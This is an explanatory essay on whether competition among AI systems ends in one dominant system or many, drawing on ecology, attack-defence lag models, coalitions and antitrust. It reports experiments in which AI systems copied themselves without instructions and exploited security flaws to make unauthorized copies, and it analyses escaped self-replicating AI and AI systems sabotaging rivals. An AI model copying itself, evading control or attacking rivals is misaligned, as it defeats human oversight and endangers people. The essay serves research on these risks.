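Breeders may also lose control of the systems they breed. Müller and colleagues reply that people will be able to judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests could miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that imperfect control over reproduction favours the systems best able to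 evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

If AI systems started reproducing in the wild, Boudry would expect an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a permanent winner. He notes that predators rarely eat all their prey, but acknowledges that prehistoric humans drove several large animals to extinction. He sees that as an unequal contest between intelligent hunters and "dumb animals", whereas escaped AI systems would face capable AI defenders. His conclusion therefore depends on the defenders not falling too far behind.

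### Attack, defence and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how far behind is too far. In their model, a new AI system first goes through a takeoff, at the end of which it can pursue its own goals and plan an attack or a defence. The lag is how much later the second system starts its takeoff. If takeoff lasts equally long for both, the leader can attack after

takeoff time + attack time

and its rival is protected after

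lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears in both expressions, so it cancels out. The leader wins if attack time is less than lag plus defence time.

Suppose the lag is 20 days, the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes 15. The attack then comes 30 days after the end of the leader's takeoff, but the defence would not be ready until day 35, so the leader wins. If the rival could prepare its defence in 5 days, it would be ready on day 25 and the rival would survive. Nobody knows these times in advance. If all three vary independently around these averages, following bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 days, the chance of a single winner is about 72 per cent with the slower defence and 28 per cent with the faster one.

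Defenders of software may have a further disadvantage. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 1 per cent chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker found. If each side finds 99, the defender still has only a 1 per cent chance of stopping the attack, because both sides must have missed the same flaw. But the defender is safe if it finds and fixes all 100. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect heavy investment to favour defence, even though attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little.

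More rivals make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat them all and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 72 per cent chance of defeating each of three rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of defeating all three would be about 37 per cent. But in a monoculture, where the rivals ran similar software, one flaw could expose them all. Differences between models would therefore help several independent powers survive.

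An AI system that could win might not attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40 and a failed attack at 30. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in seven. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −200, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. In the example with the slower defence, an attack by the second system would almost certainly fail, so a system with an even chance of being first would succeed only about 36 per cent of the time.

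The model assumes that AI systems seek power, that one successful attack permanently disables a rival, and that a completed defence stops all later attacks. Boudry disputes the first assumption in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that today's systems pursue narrow, programmed goals and have no drive to preserve themselves. But a system without that drive could still carry out an attack for a company or government that wanted to eliminate a rival. An attack could also leave backups intact or cause only temporary damage, giving the rival a chance to recover.

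### How quickly a lead grows

Some writers argue that competition alone will produce a singleton. *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, a theory and simulation project by the blogger ninjahawk, combines Lotka–Volterra competition with an equation for self-improving AI and the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire resources. It concludes that the universe will end up with one "god", the first AI system to cross a critical threshold of capability.

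Competitive exclusion by itself favours the better competitor, regardless of which arrived first. Arriving first secures a lasting win only under founder control or when the early lead grows too fast for anyone to catch up.

The growth of the lead depends on the returns to self-improvement. Suppose a leader starts at a capability of 1.1 and its rival at 1, and the rival initially improves at a rate of 1 per year. The last column of this table treats the capability ratio as Chesson's fitness ratio and gives the niche overlap below which both could persist:

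| Rate of improvement is proportional to | Leader's capability divided by rival's after 1.8 years | Both can persist if overlap is below |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of capability | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Capability | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Capability to the power of 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.29 |

With diminishing returns, the rival gradually catches up in relative terms, while with proportional returns the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. A small lead becomes overwhelming only with increasing returns, and even then two systems with different enough niches could coexist if neither attacked. The conclusion that one AI system must win therefore depends on assumptions about returns, niche overlap and imitation, as well as on competition.

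The time needed to train models and build infrastructure is a reason to expect slower divergence. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and each round of self-improvement multiplies its capability by 1.2. If each round requires three months to train a new model, the leader completes two before its rival reaches the same starting point, and its capability rises by 44 per cent. If a round takes a week, the leader completes 26 and its capability rises more than a hundredfold. Chips, power plants and data centres also take months or years to build, however quickly an AI system can design them.

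The leader then has to turn its capability into control over its rivals. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips could easily take longer than the lag. Sabotaging a rival's computers might be quicker, which makes cybersecurity especially important. But the software around a model can be improved without retraining, and METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. These delays are therefore weaker evidence for lasting plurality than they would be if progress were clearly slowing.

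### Coalitions and mergers

Unlike plankton, AI systems can use foresight to defend themselves against a leader. A virus attacks a bacterial strain only after the strain has become common, but companies, governments and AI systems can act when they see a rival pulling ahead. Suppose four competitors have strengths of 40, 25, 20 and 15. The strongest could defeat any one of the others, but the other three have a combined strength of 60. This is a form of negative frequency dependence, since the stronger a competitor grows, the more reason the others have to unite against it.

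The coalition has to form before the leader outgrows it. If the leader's strength relative to each of the others grows by 10 per cent a month, it will match all three combined in just over four months. At 1 per cent a month, it will take more than three years. Each member may also prefer to let the others bear the risk of confronting the leader, and the leader can try to split the coalition by offering one member a deal.

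Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AI systems will not avoid conflict by bargaining. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents may fight if each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or if neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. A trailing AI system gains little by making concessions if the leader would still benefit from attacking it afterwards. Large gains from trade could change this by making the trailing system more valuable to the leader as a partner. Ecological differences would help, because competitors with different strengths have more to exchange.

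Rivals might solve the problem of trust by merging into a system they build together, but they would first have to verify that system's goals. If Müller and colleagues are right that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, other AI systems may be similarly limited. Better methods of inspecting AI systems would help rivals avoid conflict, but would also make it easier for them to merge into a singleton.

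### Antitrust and state action

Governments can put the most common type at a disadvantage. Antitrust law places limits on dominant firms that smaller ones do not face, and merger review can stop rival developers from combining. However, in the United States a firm may lawfully win a monopoly by offering a better product. The law mainly restricts gaining or protecting that position by excluding competitors.

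Antitrust law also works slowly. In October 2020, the US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search, and a judge ruled against the company only in August 2024. If an AI developer's lead became decisive within months, a ruling that took this long would come too late. Emergency powers could be faster, but they would let a government choose which developers survive.

Even a successful break-up might not produce different models. If a government split an AI developer in two, each new company could start with a copy of the same model, so the monoculture would remain at first. The companies would then need different data, customers or research for their models to diverge.

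Preserving competition can also make it harder to slow down dangerous development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. The signatories warn that society may need the option to "buy time" as AI begins to automate its own research, but that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. If rivals agreed to slow down together, they could face antitrust objections, because competition law generally restricts agreements to limit output.

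A state can therefore check the leading developer, but it can also support a national champion or take over the leader. Domestic antitrust action offers little protection if the winner is abroad or under the state's own control. Several governments with independent access to AI could check one another, although the risk of conflict between them would remain.

### Why diversity is useful and why it survives

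In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that diverse communities of AI agents will make deeper discoveries than a single superintelligent agent. They expect diverse agents to explore more solutions and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. Some agents can also take creative risks while others concentrate on accuracy.

Suppose three models each solve 60 per cent of a set of problems. If their failures are independent, about 94 per cent of the problems will be solved by at least one model. If they all fail on the same problems, the three together will still solve only 60 per cent. The group also needs a way to identify the correct answer when one member finds it.

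Singer and Garzino Demo illustrate premature agreement with research on the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few continued to investigate the bacterial explanation, which later proved correct. A community of AI agents trained to favour the most likely answer could abandon a good hypothesis in the same way.

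This argument gives customers a reason to use several models, especially ones that make different mistakes. A model that complements the market leader could become more valuable as more people use the leader. But one developer could build the whole team of diverse agents, so the argument supports variety between agents more strongly than a plurality of independent developers. Diversity could also disappear despite being useful, since a company may save money now by using one model even if research suffers later.

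Arguments from nature need similar caution, since researchers can study only the communities that survived, and a new mix of competitors may not be stable. After people introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria, hundreds of native fish species declined or disappeared. The brown tree snake, accidentally brought to Guam, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Boudry's observation that parasites rarely eliminate their hosts has the same problem, because a parasite that wiped out its only host species would usually have died out too.

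The objection is weaker against mechanisms that researchers have tested directly. When biologists change the proportions of two bacterial strains and each recovers from rarity, luck alone does not explain why both survive. These experiments leave open whether a rare AI system would recover similarly among competitors that can copy, redesign and attack one another.

### Whether many AI systems would be safer for people

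Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect people to be safer with many AI systems because some might share human values and because people could form alliances with them, much as small countries gain influence by joining larger coalitions. People could also learn from mistakes, since one badly designed system would not necessarily control everything.

The opposing argument is that competition can favour AI systems that neglect people. Suppose one system reinvests all its output and doubles in size every year. Another spends some of its output on helping people and grows by 95 per cent a year. If they start at the same size, the helpful system's share falls to about 22 per cent after 50 years. Human customers could reverse this by rewarding helpful systems, but only while they control enough of the resources that AI systems need.

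People may also be among the losers. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. The system would not have to be more intelligent than people. Rabies, for example, manipulates far more intelligent animals. A rich variety of AI systems could therefore coexist while excluding humans, and wars between them could harm people even if no system was trying to.

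The centre reports that *Evolvable AI* calls for complete, centralized human control over AI reproduction. Making this work worldwide would require an authority with some of the powers of a singleton. Boudry also supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, but he objects to a general appeal to precaution because restrictions can prevent large benefits. His example is opposition to nuclear energy, which prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels.

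Measures that promote plurality can have drawbacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that adding developers shortens the lag between them but makes it harder for humanity to refrain from building dangerous AI. If AI systems were more different, safety methods that work on one could fail on another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about automatically finding and repairing security flaws, which would protect people as well as rival AI systems.
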